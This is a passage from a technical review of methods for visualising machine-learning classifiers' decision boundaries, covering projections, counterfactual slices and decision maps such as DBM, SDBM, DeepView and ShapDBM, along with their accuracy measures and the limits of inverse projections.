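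Duch (2018), in *Coloring black boxes*, projects only the network's outputs, not the features. For wines from three grape varieties, each corner of a triangle represents a variety, and a wine lands near a corner if the network is confident of that variety. Two networks that made no errors on the training data produced visibly different plots, and the one with a few wines isolated from the rest of their class did significantly worse on new wines. Someone could use such a plot to choose between networks with equal accuracy, but it doesn't show which measurements would have to change for a wine to cross the boundary.

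### Fitting the projection to the classifier

In a tour, a person searches for a good view. Jorgensen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Visualizations of Data Spaces for Classification Problems*, compute one, by choosing the linear projection that minimises

α × (error in reconstructing the features) + (1 − α) × (error in reconstructing the classifier's scores).

The user sets α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the method is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most without using the classifier. As α falls, the projection increasingly favours the directions that determine the scores. For a linear classifier with two classes, Jorgensen and colleagues recommend a low value such as 0.05. One axis then captures the scores almost completely, and the other shows variation that does not affect them. With more classes, two axes are generally too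 few to recover all the scores.

The maps were tested by training a new logistic regression on the two coordinates of each data point. One test used 769 X-ray spectra of sulfur compounds, and the task was to tell whether the sulfur belonged to an aromatic system. The new classifier was right 48% of the time with PCA coordinates and 77% with coordinates from the proposed method. On MNIST, the proposed method did not separate the digits. A logistic regression on all the pixels reached 92% accuracy, but two linear dimensions could not hold the information it used. UMAP, a non-linear projection, separated the digits far better.

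These tests measure how well the map predicts the true classes, not how well it matches the original classifier. In a test on toxic molecules, logistic regression trained on the map predicted the classes better than logistic regression trained on all the features. The two classifiers therefore disagree about some molecules, so the boundary on the map can't be assumed to be the full classifier's boundary.

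### Slices for what-if questions

Patients and doctors often want to know what would have to be different for one particular person to get another label. Sohns, Garth and Leitte (2023), in *Decision Boundary Visualization for Counterfactual Reasoning*, answer this with a slice through that person's data. If p1 and p2 are two directions in the space of features and i is the person's input, the pixel (x, y) stands for the input

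i + x·p1 + y·p2.

The software runs the classifier on the input that each pixel represents and colours the pixel by the label. The slice's directions come from PCA, so moving across it changes correlated features together. A step to the right might raise both glucose and blood pressure, which is more realistic than raising one and holding the other fixed. By default, the slice follows the correlations in the whole dataset. The user can instead base it on the person's nearest neighbours, half with the person's label and half with a different one, which turns the plane towards a nearby boundary.

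Selecting another person moves the plane, and the user can also fix features that a person cannot change, such as age. The label at every pixel stays exact. Distances within the plane are also accurate, because a centimetre on the screen represents the same amount of change everywhere. The tool also projects real people onto the slice as coloured circles. These projections are not exact, because most of the people lie off the plane. Sohns and colleagues treat a difference in colour between the circles and the background as a warning that the slice is a poor guide to the classifier's behaviour on those people.

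Their main example is a random forest trained on diabetes data from 768 women, with eight features. It labelled one diabetic woman healthy. If her BMI had been one point higher, it would have labelled her diabetic, so an automatic explanation might have been that a slightly higher BMI would change the result. The slice showed that this was true only in a small patch around her, and that a gain of three points would make the label "healthy" again. A more general answer was that glucose above 155 or a BMI above 47 would lead to the label "diabetic". They also found three changes that each made "diabetic" less likely on its own but together produced that label, which a set of one-feature charts would not have shown.

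Unlike an island on a decision map, the small patch is certainly part of the classifier's behaviour, but its size is harder to judge. Because the patch is small, Sohns and colleagues conclude that the behaviour does not extend to similar patients, and they suspect overfitting. But a slice through the edge of a large zone would also show a small patch, and a parallel slice could show a much larger one. Moving the slice to a few similar patients would be a useful check.

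They also compared their slices with two kinds of decision map. In the table, distance is the average change in the features needed to reach the closest pixel of another colour, and smaller is better. The correlation is between this distance and the distance to the closest differently labelled input that an optimisation algorithm could find. For each dataset and measure, the table gives the result for the better of the two decision maps.

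| Dataset | Distance, decision map | Distance, slice | Correlation, decision map | Correlation, slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 12.30 | 11.92 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Diabetes | 7.18 | 5.07 | −0.05 | 0.37 |
| Robot navigation | 22.33 | 14.97 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Space shuttle | 9.90 | 7.57 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

The slices showed closer boundaries than the decision maps on all four datasets. This is not very surprising, since each slice passes through the input being examined, while a decision map has to represent every input at once. The correlations are low even for the slices, so an input that looks far from the boundary on a slice may be close to it in a direction the slice leaves out. The comparison involved no users, and Sohns and colleagues say that a study with novices and experts is still needed.

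### How many slices a supervisor would need

For a classifier with n features, there are n(n − 1)/2 ways to choose the two that vary. The clinic's seven features give 21 pairs. If each of the other five can be low, medium or high, every pair has 3^5 = 243 slices, or 5,103 in total. Looking at each for ten seconds would take about 14 hours, even though three values per feature is a coarse grid. With 30 features, there are 435 pairs for a single patient. With images, changing two pixels at a time would show very little, so researchers usually take slices through whole images.

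A supervisor who knows something about the form of the classifier needs far fewer slices. In the clinic's linear classifier, changing a patient's age shifts the boundary line in the plane of glucose and BMI without tilting it, so two slices are enough to work out the effect of age. Two slices also determine the rest in the example with x2·x3, but only for someone who already knows the formula. Without such knowledge, a supervisor can't assume that the boundary at a value between two slices resembles the boundary in either slice.

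It also helps to concentrate on places where there are data. Laa and colleagues give a formula for the number of points inside a slice when N points evenly fill a ball of radius R in p dimensions. If the slice includes everything within a distance h of the plane, the number is

(N/2) × (h/R)^(p−2) × (p − (p − 2)(h/R)²).

With 10,000 points and h equal to half the radius, a slice through the centre contains 4,375 points in four dimensions, 156 points in ten dimensions, and on average less than one point in twenty dimensions. Moving the slice helps less as dimensions are added. With three features, a series of parallel slices covers the whole space, but with more features there is more than one hidden direction, and moving the slice along one leaves the others unexplored.

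Real data are more clustered than this. The software described in *Conditional Visualization for Statistical Models* (2016) shows one exact slice at a time, together with the observations near it. *Interactive slice visualization for exploring machine learning models* (Hurley, O'Connell and Domijan, 2021) added ways to choose the slices automatically. In a test on 2,000 house sales with 15 features, slices through randomly chosen houses had 16 observations nearby on average, and slices through the centres of clusters had about 34. In evenly spread artificial data, both methods found only about one nearby observation. With thirty slices through cluster centres, roughly three quarters of the observations in the real datasets were not near any slice.

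### How the choice of slice can favour a conclusion

Suppose x2 in the three-feature example is a blood test result and x3 is the patient's sex, coded as 1 or −1. A vendor could present the slice for one sex to show that a higher test result raises the predicted risk, and a critic could present the slice for the other sex to show the opposite.

This can happen by accident. Laa and colleagues note that the centre of the data is a natural starting point for a slice. If half the patients are of each sex, the average of x3 is 0, so a slice through the centre sets x3 to a value no patient has. On that slice the blood test has no effect on the label, although it affects the label for patients of both sexes. Averaging the scores over all patients gives the same false impression, because the average of x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 is x1.

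The angle of a slice also affects whether it shows a boundary. Sohns and colleagues point out that a plane chosen by PCA may not contain one. Such a slice has a single colour, which makes the classifier look very stable around the patient. They orient their neighbour-based slices towards a boundary, which helps with what-if questions, but a collection of these slices could make every patient look like a borderline case.

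A supervisor can guard against this by fixing the rule for choosing slices before seeing any of them. Several of the rules that Hurley and colleagues offer are themselves biased. One selects inputs that the classifier gets wrong, which helps to find faults but not to judge how common they are. Another selects inputs on which two classifiers disagree. Cluster centres represent typical inputs and may miss a rare group of patients.

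Choosing patients at random avoids these biases but supports only modest conclusions. If the supervisor looks at the glucose and BMI slice for 30 random patients and finds no strange pockets, up to about one patient in ten could still have a pocket in that slice, at 95% confidence. The other 20 pairs of features would need their own slices.

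## How decision maps are computed and how well they match the classifier

A slice shows the classifier's decisions exactly, but most of the data lie far from it. A decision map shows all the data in one picture and colours the space between them. The software needs a full input for every pixel and has to generate nearly all of these inputs artificially. How well the map matches the classifier depends largely on these artificial inputs.

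### From data to coloured pixels

Take a classifier f trained on MNIST, where every image has 784 features. Making a decision map of it takes five steps.

1. Project the data. A projection P gives each image x a position P(x) on the plane, usually so that similar images land close together.
2. Learn an inverse projection, P⁻¹, which turns a position back into an image. It learns from the pairs of positions and images produced in step 1, and training minimises the difference between x and P⁻¹(P(x)).
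3. Lay a grid of pixels over the plane and turn each pixel p into a full image, P⁻¹(p).
4. Run the classifier on that image to get its label, f(P⁻¹(p)).
5. Colour the pixel by the label.

A map of 300 × 300 pixels needs 90,000 invented images. A decision boundary appears wherever neighbouring pixels have different colours.

The inverse projection P⁻¹ cannot be exact, because two coordinates are not enough to recover 784 independent values. Many different images would land on the same pixel, and P⁻¹ returns only one. The pixel's colour shows the label the classifier gave that image. Real images that land there may look quite different from it, so a supervisor who takes the colour to be their label can be wrong.

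Since each pixel corresponds to a full input, software can also colour the map by the value of a single feature, which partly makes up for the map's missing axes. Wang did this for an SVM that uses trace elements such as nickel and gold to identify the type of ore deposit a pyrite sample came from. The area with more than 1,000 parts per million of nickel matched the zone for magmatic nickel-copper deposits, which agrees with what geologists already knew. But the nickel values between the data points are estimates, only as good as the inverse projection that produced them.

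### DBM, SDBM and DeepView

The three best-known methods follow these steps but arrange the data differently. The decision boundary map (DBM) method lets the user choose any projection, commonly UMAP or t-SNE, which both try to keep close neighbours together even if that distorts larger distances. An early inverse projection, iLAMP, averaged nearby data points. NNInv, a faster and more accurate neural network, later replaced it. DBM's projection uses only the features, so the classifier affects the colours but not the layout. In the original version, real inputs that landed on a pixel also helped determine its colour, and the software added synthetic inputs where there were too few real ones.

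SDBM, or supervised decision boundary map, learns the projection and its inverse together. *SDBM*, by Oliveira, Espadoto and colleagues, describes a neural network that compresses each input to two numbers and then expands them back into a full input. Training penalises poor reconstructions and wrong predictions of the input's class. The layout depends on the dataset's true labels, not on the classifier's output, so several classifiers can share one layout and one set of generated inputs. Any difference in colour between their maps is therefore a real difference between the classifiers. However, the user can't choose the projection.

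DeepView lets the classifier influence the layout. It first measures the distance between two inputs by moving from one to the other in a straight line, in n small steps through the points p_0, p_1, …, p_n, and adding up

(1 − λ) × (change in the classifier's probabilities) + λ × (ordinary distance)

over the steps. Two cats separated by a region that the classifier labels "dog" therefore end up far apart, because the probabilities change on the way into the region and again on the way out. UMAP then arranges the inputs by these distances. The inverse projection is a weighted average of learned inputs, one for each data point, with more weight on those that are close on the plane.

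Using the classifier's output to arrange the photographs made a large difference in *DeepView*'s test on 300 photographs from CIFAR-10. When UMAP used ordinary distances, a photograph's five nearest neighbours on the plane predicted the network's label for it 18.3% of the time. With λ = 0.65, they predicted it 96.3% of the time. Photographs with the same label cluster partly because the method uses the network's output to place them, so the clusters are not independent evidence that the network has found a natural grouping.

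A similar concern applies to SDBM, which lets class labels drive the projection. Rodrigues, Espadoto and colleagues called this risky in their 2019 paper on DBM, *Constructing and Visualizing High-Quality Classifier Decision Boundary Maps*, because the result no longer shows the actual data space. Three of them later worked on SDBM.

### How a fragmented map can make a sound classifier look faulty

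Suppose a classifier uses only one feature and labels an input positive when that feature is above zero. The projection arranges the inputs in a row by a different feature, such as background colour, and along that row the values of the first feature alternate between +1 and −1. The classifier has a single boundary and makes no mistakes, but the map shows a boundary between every pair of neighbours.

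If the inverse projection reproduces every input exactly, map accuracy is still 100%. But learned inverse projections tend to smooth their output. Suppose this one returns the average of the input at each position and its two neighbours. For an input of +1, the average is (−1 + 1 − 1)/3 = −1/3, so its pixel gets the negative colour. For an input of −1, the average is +1/3, so its pixel gets the positive colour. Apart from the two ends of the row, every pixel has the wrong colour, and map accuracy is close to zero even though the classifier is perfect. If the row is rearranged so that all the −1s come first, the map has one boundary and every pixel has the right colour.

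Rodrigues and colleagues found that the choice of projection matters even for an easy task. They trained four classifiers to tell T-shirts from ankle boots in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The classifiers were a logistic regression, a random forest, a convolutional network and a k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which labels an input by a vote among the most similar training examples. All four were almost perfectly accurate, so a good map should show two compact zones with a smooth boundary. Of the 28 projections they tried, t-SNE, UMAP and a few others came close. Others, including random projections, broke up the zones or gave them ragged edges. The classifiers were the same each time, so the projections must have caused these differences.

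On all ten types of clothing, maps made with the same projection looked much alike for all four classifiers. If a supervisor compares two classifiers using maps made with different projections, the differences they see may therefore come mostly from the projections.

Oliveira and colleagues saw a more extreme case with phone sensor data on everyday activities such as walking and sitting. The DBM maps of three classifiers were so noisy that the classifiers seemed to change their labels almost at random, although two of them, a logistic regression and a random forest, were about 98% accurate on test data. A logistic regression's boundaries cannot twist like that. SDBM produced smooth, connected zones for the same classifiers. However, the comparison used iLAMP, an older inverse projection, for DBM, which may have caused some of the noise. Oliveira and colleagues judged the maps by eye, and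 say that maps are hard to assess formally when nobody knows the true shape of the zones.

Smoothness is poor evidence that a map is right, because real boundaries can be complicated. Rodrigues and colleagues list three possible causes of a small island of colour:

- The projection may have put an input among others that it does not resemble.
- Similar inputs may really belong to different classes, and the classifier has correctly learned this.
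- The classifier may have made a mistake.

White dots mark every misclassified test image, which helps tell the three possible causes of an island apart. An island full of white dots probably comes from classification errors, while one without any could come from either of the other two causes. This check is impossible for new inputs whose true labels are unknown.

They also suggest removing badly placed points before building the map. For each point, the software compares its k nearest neighbours on the plane with its k nearest neighbours in the full data, and divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours in the two lists combined. With k = 10 and five shared neighbours, the score is 5/15, or 0.33. Removing the 15% to 20% of points with the lowest scores removed many islands but changed the main zones little. The cleaned map should come with a list of the points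 removed, because a point can score badly for being unusual, and unusual inputs are often the ones a supervisor needs to see.

### What the quality measures miss

Map accuracy is the most direct measure of whether a map matches its classifier. It is the share of data points x for which

f(P⁻¹(P(x))) = f(x).

Names for this measure vary. Wang calls it data consistency, and uses "map accuracy" for the share of points whose pixel has the colour of their true label. The difference matters when the classifier makes mistakes. Wang's pyrite classifier was right about 91% of the test samples, and the colours on its SDBM map were right about 88%. The map and the classifier disagreed on about 10% of the samples. For some of these, the map was right and the classifier was wrong, which kept the gap between their accuracies to about 3 percentage points.

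Map accuracy also depends on which data points the test uses. *DeepView* reports 99.5% agreement for the CIFAR-10 photographs used to fit its inverse projection, but 83.3% for photographs held out from the fitting. The held-out set had 90 photographs (30% of 300), so 83.3% means 75 matches, and chance alone could move that figure by seven or eight points either way. On Fashion-MNIST the gap was smaller, at 98.6% for fitted images and 95.0% for held-out ones. The held-out figure is more useful to a supervisor, who wants to know about inputs that did not help build the map.

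Map accuracy reflects only the pixels where data points fall. A 500 × 500 map has 250,000 pixels, so 10,000 images can test at most 4% of them. The remaining pixels, which include most of the space between clusters, could have any colour without affecting the score. This is a problem because filling in that space is the main reason for making a decision map instead of a scatter plot.

The round-trip error measures how much an input changes when it goes to the plane and back. It is the average of

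‖x − P⁻¹(P(x))‖²

over the data. A large error may do no harm, and a small one may change the label. In the clinic, the threshold for a 50-year-old with a BMI of 32 is a glucose level of 120. If such a patient has a glucose level of 160 and comes back from the round trip with 140, the label is still "high risk". If the patient starts at 121 and comes back with 119, the label changes, although the squared error is only a hundredth of the size.

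Wang proposes further measures that cover every pixel. Map consistency checks whether the invented input at a pixel keeps its label after another round trip. Class stability repeats the trip up to ten times and counts the trips completed before the label changes, which is useful for anyone who plans to add inputs from the map to the training data. A third measure, the gradient, is how much the invented input changes between neighbouring pixels. Where it is large, neighbouring pixels stand for very different inputs, and the map's colours are less trustworthy.

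A useless map can score very well on all three measures. If an inverse projection returned the same patient for every pixel, the map would be a single colour, with perfect consistency and stability and a gradient of zero. Map accuracy would reveal the problem as long as the classifier gave the data more than one label. The three measures test only the map's internal coherence, so they can supplement a comparison with labels for real inputs but not replace it.

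Even where a map's labels match the classifier's, an input shown deep inside a zone may be close to the decision boundary, so a supervisor can't assume that it is safely classified. Rodrigues and colleagues estimated the distance from each pixel's input to the boundary. One of their methods searched for the smallest change to an input that would give it a different label. For their Fashion-MNIST network, tiny changes were enough almost everywhere on the map, including deep inside the zones. Wang recommends showing the distance to the boundary alongside the map, together with the distance from each pixel's input to the nearest training example. The second distance is especially helpful for judging colours in the empty parts of the map.

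### Comparing the three methods

Wang, Machado and Telea (2023) provide the most systematic comparison of DBM, SDBM and DeepView in *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models*. They tested the methods with several classifiers on five datasets, using UMAP and NNInv for DBM.

| Dataset | Contents | Training examples | Test examples | Features | Classes |
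|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic blobs | Artificial, well-separated clusters | 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 5 |
| Human activity | Phone sensor readings | 5,000 | 2,352 | 561 | 6 |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 5,000 | 5,000 | 784 | 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Pictures of clothing | 5,000 | 5,000 | 784 | 10 |
| Reuters | News reports | 5,000 | 2,432 | 5,000 | 6 |

No method consistently outperformed the others on every measure. The comparison also showed that each map covers only a surface within the space of inputs.

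Wang and colleagues turned their results into a procedure for choosing a method. Users who already have a projection in mind should choose DBM. Those who want a smooth map, or who have a lot of data and need speed, should rule out DeepView. If several options remain, users should choose by computing the quality measures for their own classifier and data. This last step is probably the most important, because a method that works well on digits may do badly on news reports. However, users who choose standard t-SNE cannot measure agreement on held-out data, because it cannot place new points on an existing layout.

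The methods differ greatly in speed. In Oliveira and colleagues' test with 500 features, a 300 × 300 map took about five minutes with DBM and iLAMP and about seven seconds with SDBM. DeepView needed around 90 seconds to calculate distances alone for 600 images, and doubling the number of images would roughly quadruple that time. Computing time also grows with the number of pixels, so doubling the width and height of a map makes it take four times as long (Wang, Grosu and Telea, 2025, *Computing fast and accurate maps for explaining classification models*). Wang's thesis describes a shortcut that makes maps about ten times faster by assuming that they vary smoothly, but it could plausibly miss a very small island.

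A decision map may also change if the classifier is trained on slightly different data. Oliveira, Espadoto and colleagues (2023), in *Stability Analysis of Supervised Decision Boundary Maps*, varied the type and amount of change to the training set and found that SDBM's maps were stable. They knew of no earlier study that had tested this for a comparable method. The result is reassuring for a supervisor who fears that a few training examples determine the whole map. But stability is only good if the classifier's behaviour is stable too, because a map that never changed would pass any such test and hide the effect of retraining. A fuller test would compare the amount of change in the map to the number of real inputs whose predicted labels change.

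### Arranging images by what the classifier uses

In the row of +1s and −1s, the map became correct once the layout followed the feature the classifier used. ShapDBM, introduced by Watkin and colleagues, uses Shapley values to apply this idea to images.

A Shapley value measures how much one feature contributes to the classifier's output for one input. It is a weighted average of how much the output changes when the feature is added to each combination of the other features. For the clinic's linear score, this equals the feature's weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average value. Suppose the average patient has a glucose level of 120 and a BMI of 30, which gives a score of −0.2. For a patient with a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 32, glucose contributes 0.04 × 30 = 1.2 and BMI contributes 0.10 × 2 = 0.2. Adding these to −0.2 gives the patient's score of 1.2.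 A feature that the classifier ignores contributes zero, so two patients who differ only in that feature have the same Shapley values.

A colour image of 28 × 28 pixels has 2,352 features, far too many to try every combination, so Watkin and colleagues estimated the Shapley values with a standard approximation, using 100 sample images for comparison. They then used t-SNE to arrange the images by these values instead of their pixel values. The inverse projection still had to return ordinary images, because the classifier takes those as input. Everything else worked as in DBM.

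They tested the method on convolutional networks trained on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of street numbers) and CIFAR-4 (the aeroplanes, cats, deer and ships from CIFAR-10).

| Dataset | Network accuracy | Map accuracy, ordinary layout | Map accuracy, Shapley layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| SVHN | 95.3% | 25.3% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-4 | 89.9% | 49.4% | 44.4% |

The paper's text gives 95.8% instead of 96.8% for the ordinary MNIST map, but the ordinary layout is better either way. A perfect map would have a map accuracy of 100% whether the network was good or bad, so the first column is not a target for the other two.

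On SVHN, the improvement is too large to be an accident, and it also appeared in a subset of 10,000 photographs, where map accuracy rose from 28.7% to 86.2%. Watkin and colleagues suspect that the ordinary layout groups the photographs partly by colour, which has little to do with which digit they show. When the inverse projection blends neighbouring photographs, it can turn one digit into another, as in one example where a "2" became a "3". If the network correctly labels the new image "3", the pixel gets the wrong colour for the original "2", and the map appears to show a network error that the inverse projection caused.

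The 85.4% may still be too high, because Watkin and colleagues computed it on the images they used to build the map, and *DeepView*'s results show how much agreement can fall on held-out images. The Shapley map also has some small islands, particularly where the zone for "1" meets those for "3" and "7". Some of its larger divisions seem meaningful. For example, the label "3" has three separate zones, for light, grey and dark digits, and Watkin and colleagues later used this observation in a retraining experiment.

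The maps match the classifier much less well on CIFAR-4. Both have the wrong colour for more than half of the images, and the Shapley map is the less accurate of the two. It gives the right colour to 94% of the images that the network labels "ship", but the network gives that label to only about a third of the images that fall on ship-coloured pixels. The map gives the right colour to just 16% of the images that the network labels "aeroplane". Someone who trusted the map would conclude that the network often mistakes other objects for ships, when it labels 89.9% of the images correctly. Watkin and colleagues still prefer the Shapley map because it is less fragmented and separates the classes more clearly. However, a tidy map with the wrong labels could mislead a supervisor more than a messy one, because it gives less reason for doubt.

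They chose four classes because their first maps of all ten CIFAR-10 classes had an accuracy below 20%. *DeepView*'s accuracy of 83.3% on held-out CIFAR-10 photographs is far higher, but it came from a different network and a map of only 300 photographs, so we cannot tell from these two figures which method is better.

ShapDBM is also slow. Estimating the Shapley values took about 21 hours for SVHN, although a map of the 10,000-photograph subset took about three hours.

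### Whether poor reconstructions are harmless

The Shapley layout often makes the invented images worse. On SVHN, their colours were muted, though the digits were better shaped than with the ordinary layout. On CIFAR-4, neither layout produced images that resembled the originals, apart from the faint outline of some deer. Watkin and colleagues argue that this is not a problem, because a decision map should show how the model behaves, not what the data look like. They add that poor reconstructions are farther from the data, so the map covers more of the model's behaviour.

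The reply is partly right. A map doesn't need attractive images, and it can ignore any detail that doesn't affect the label. The SVHN maps support this. Judging them by colour would have favoured the ordinary layout, which recovered colour better, but the Shapley layout recovered the digits' shapes better and agreed with the network far more often.

On CIFAR-4, however, the reconstructions lost information that the network needed. For more than half of the images, the network labelled the smudged reconstruction differently from the original photograph. The map does show the model's behaviour, but on smudged images that no user would submit. Watkin and colleagues say a decision map is meant to capture how the model behaves on the dataset, and by that standard the poor reconstructions made the map substantially worse.

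Showing regions far from the data does not in itself make a map more useful. Random noise is very far from any photograph, and most supervisors would have little use for a map of the labels that a network gives to noise. The MNIST map has a milder form of this problem. Much of the space between its clusters has the colour for "8", and the inverse projection generates images there that are unlike those in any cluster. A supervisor might conclude that the network is biased towards "8", although it may rarely receive such images.

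Supervisors can check this by looking at the invented images behind the pixels that interest them. If a person can't tell what an image shows, its label is weak evidence about how the network treats real photographs. The network's labels for real photographs in the same area are better evidence. If the area has no real photographs, the supervisor has to decide whether the classifier will ever receive anything like the invented images.

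## How much of the input space a decision map shows

Map accuracy measures whether a decision map has the right colours where data fall on it, but not how much of the input space the map shows. Each pixel represents one full input, and together these inputs form a surface in the input space. The classifier also labels every input off that surface, but the map does not show those labels.

Wang and Telea (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, studied the surface in the input space that a decision map shows, using DBM, SDBM and DeepView. They concluded that the boundary on a map is only the curve where this surface crosses the classifier's true boundary. For a classifier of MNIST digits, that curve is a one-dimensional part of a 783-dimensional boundary. A decision map is in effect a curved slice through the input space, and the user usually does not know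 where the slice runs.

### One classifier on three surfaces

Take the earlier classifier that labels an input positive when x1 + x2·x3 > 0. Its positive zone is a single piece, because raising x1 far enough makes any input positive. Suppose that three inverse projections turn the pixel (u, v) into different inputs:

- (u, v, 0) gives a score of u, so the boundary on the map is a straight line.
- (u, v, v) gives a score of u + v², so the boundary is a parabola.
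- (−0.25, u, v) gives a positive label only where u·v > 0.25, so the map has two separate positive zones in opposite corners.

All three maps have the correct label at every pixel. But a supervisor who saw only the last one would probably conclude that the positive zone is in two pieces, because the inputs that connect the pieces have higher values of x1 and are not on the map. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a surface may pass through only one piece of a zone that has two.

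### Comparing maps with the true zones

When a classifier uses only three features, researchers can draw its true zones and check what a map has missed. Wang and Telea used three measurements of each of 100 iris flowers from two slightly overlapping species. They trained six classifiers: a logistic regression, an SVM, a random forest, a neural network, a decision tree and a k-nearest-neighbours classifier. To find the true zones, they ran each classifier on a grid of 150 × 150 × 150 points. They drew the surface behind each decision map in the same three-dimensional space.

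The maps showed that the logistic regression, SVM and neural network had smooth boundaries and that the other three classifiers had more jagged ones. However, one of the decision tree's zones consisted of two separate pieces, and only DBM's map showed both.

The surfaces also ran through different parts of the space. The DBM and SDBM surfaces were smooth sheets that passed among the flowers but could not get close to all of them, so these maps partly show how the classifier behaves away from its training data. DeepView's surface was crumpled and ran from flower to flower, so its map mostly shows behaviour close to the training data. DeepView's surface also changes with the classifier, so two DeepView maps may differ because the classifiers' boundaries differ or because the maps cut through those boundaries in different places.

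A later study, *Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps* (Wang and Telea, 2025), weakened both encouraging results. It repeated the experiment with six inverse projections, and none of the maps showed the tree's two pieces. DBM's map no longer showed them when DBM used MDS, which tries to preserve the distances between points, instead of UMAP. Its earlier success therefore seems to have depended on where its surface happened to run. A supervisor could not have caught the error by comparing the six maps, because they all agreed.

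The later study also found that DeepView and iLAMP, the older inverse projection, gave smooth classifiers complicated boundaries on the map, because both methods produce crumpled surfaces. For example, a classifier that labels an input positive when x1 + x3 > 0 has a flat boundary. If the inverse projection turns (u, v) into (u, v, 0.2·sin(20v)), the surface is rippled, and the boundary on the map is the wavy line u = −0.2·sin(20v). A ragged boundary on such a map is therefore weak evidence that the classifier is complicated.

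### Measuring the surface with hundreds of features

Nobody can draw the surface in a space of 784 features, so Wang and Telea estimated its intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a set of points varies locally. In the 2024 study, they ran PCA on each point's 120 nearest neighbours and counted the principal components needed to account for more than 95% of the variance. They then averaged the counts over all the points. If the first three components in a neighbourhood account for 70%, 26% and 2%, the count is two.

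They applied this to five datasets of 5,000 examples each, before and after projecting the data onto the plane and mapping it back. An ideal inverse projection would leave the data's dimension unchanged.

| Data | Features | Original data | After DBM | After SDBM | After DeepView |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic blobs | 10 | 9.67 | 2.37 | 2.07 | 3.74 |
| Synthetic blobs | 30 | 26.05 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.58 |
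| Synthetic blobs | 100 | 66.13 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.67 |
| Human activity | 561 | 54.01 | 2.94 | 2.02 | 6.85 |
| MNIST | 784 | 53.33 | 3.85 | 1.96 | 6.02 |

A map that shows only a surface can still give values above two. The 120 neighbours make up 2.4% of the dataset, so they can spread across a bend or several folds, and a folded surface extends in more than two directions. To measure the maps themselves, Wang and Telea used the inputs behind all the pixels of a 500 × 500 map, where 120 neighbours usually cover a much smaller patch. DBM and SDBM had a dimension of exactly two almost everywhere. DeepView averaged 2.20, with values of up to nine near the data points, but when Wang and Telea enlarged such areas and sampled them more finely, the dimension there was also close to two.

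The figures for the original data are less certain. Earlier studies put the intrinsic dimension of MNIST at 13 to 33, well below 53.33. The blobs with 100 features vary in 100 directions by design, but their measured dimension was only 66.13. In 2025, Wang and Telea counted the components that each accounted for at least 1% of the variance. By that measure, MNIST had a dimension of 20.04 before the round trip, and after it 4.71 with DBM, 2.47 with SDBM and 7.60 with DeepView. The two sets of figures are not comparable, but both show a large loss.

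Wang and Telea acknowledge that they used only two real datasets, and that non-linear estimates or a neighbourhood size that adapts to the data might give different results. They also used only logistic regression for these measurements because, they say, the classifier plays no part in the inverse projection. That is true of DBM and SDBM, but DeepView arranges the data partly by the classifier's output, so its measurements could change with another classifier.

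A surface has no volume in a space of three or more dimensions, however large it is, so a two-dimensional map of a dataset with a dimension of 20 covers a zero share of the space, not a tenth. The measurements show that the maps leave out most of the directions in which the data vary, but not how many real inputs lie close enough to the surface for its labels to apply.

### Whether the result is obvious

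Wang and Telea point out that a decision map could show more than a surface in the input space, even though it starts from a flat image. In 1890, the mathematician Giuseppe Peano described a continuous curve that passes through every point of a square, although a curve has only one dimension. Similar constructions could in principle map a flat image onto a space with many dimensions. DBM, SDBM and DeepView use complicated non-linear methods, so nobody knew before the measurements how close their output was to a simple sheet.

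The reply is mathematically correct, but the objection holds for the methods in use. As Wang and Telea point out, these methods are built from differentiable functions, which cannot fill a space in this way, so the existence of a surface was predictable. The measurements are informative mainly because they show how crumpled each surface is. They also provide a test for any future method said to show more.

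A space-filling map would be of little practical use. A 500 × 500 map has 250,000 pixels, too few to show every combination of high and low values for even 18 features. Neighbouring pixels would often represent very different inputs, so the colours would form a speckled pattern instead of readable zones. More pixels would not make the pattern easier to read.

### When a surface is enough

A surface could be enough if the data vary in only two directions. If the clinic's seven measurements all depended on two underlying quantities, for example, every patient would lie on one two-dimensional surface within the seven-dimensional space. More generally, according to *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations* (2026), if the data lie on a smooth surface of k dimensions and the boundary cuts cleanly through it, the part of the boundary within the data has k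 − 1 dimensions. With k = 2, this part is a curve, and a decision map could show all of it if the map's surface followed the patients' surface. For MNIST, the estimates of 13 to 33 dimensions would mean that this part of the boundary has 12 to 32 dimensions, and the map still shows only a curve within it.

Real patients would lie near such a surface, not exactly on it, and close to the boundary a small distance can change the label, as when the glucose level in the earlier example went from 121 to 119. Deep networks can have boundaries very close to ordinary inputs in directions in which the data rarely vary, so even a map that follows the data perfectly may not show them.

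A surface can also be enough when the data vary in many directions but the label depends on only one or two. A linear classifier's label, for example, depends only on the score, so a supervisor who sees how the score varies across the map loses little by not seeing the rest. But the supervisor has to know from the form of the classifier that the label depends on so few directions, because the map shows nothing about the directions it leaves out.

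### Smooth surfaces or close ones

If every map shows only a surface, users need to choose a good map. In 2025, Wang and Telea compared DBM, SDBM and DeepView with iLAMP and two other inverse projections. One uses radial basis functions (RBF), which blend nearby data points smoothly. The other, iMDS, estimates an input's position from its distances to randomly chosen data points.

The surfaces showed a trade-off between smoothness and closeness to the data. DBM and SDBM gave the smoothest surfaces, but these did not pass exactly through the data. DeepView's surface followed the data more closely but was crumpled. iLAMP reproduced every data point exactly, but its surface had sharp creases and gaps between the points. RBF also reproduced every data point, and its surface was smoother than iLAMP's.

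iMDS did not avoid the trade-off, even though its maps had about as many dimensions as the data. Its images of digits were essentially noise. On MNIST, its average squared error after a round trip was about 619,000, compared with 0.05 or less for DBM, SDBM and DeepView. Its output was roughly a flat plane with a lot of random scatter. A high intrinsic dimension is therefore a sign of good coverage only if the inputs also resemble real ones.

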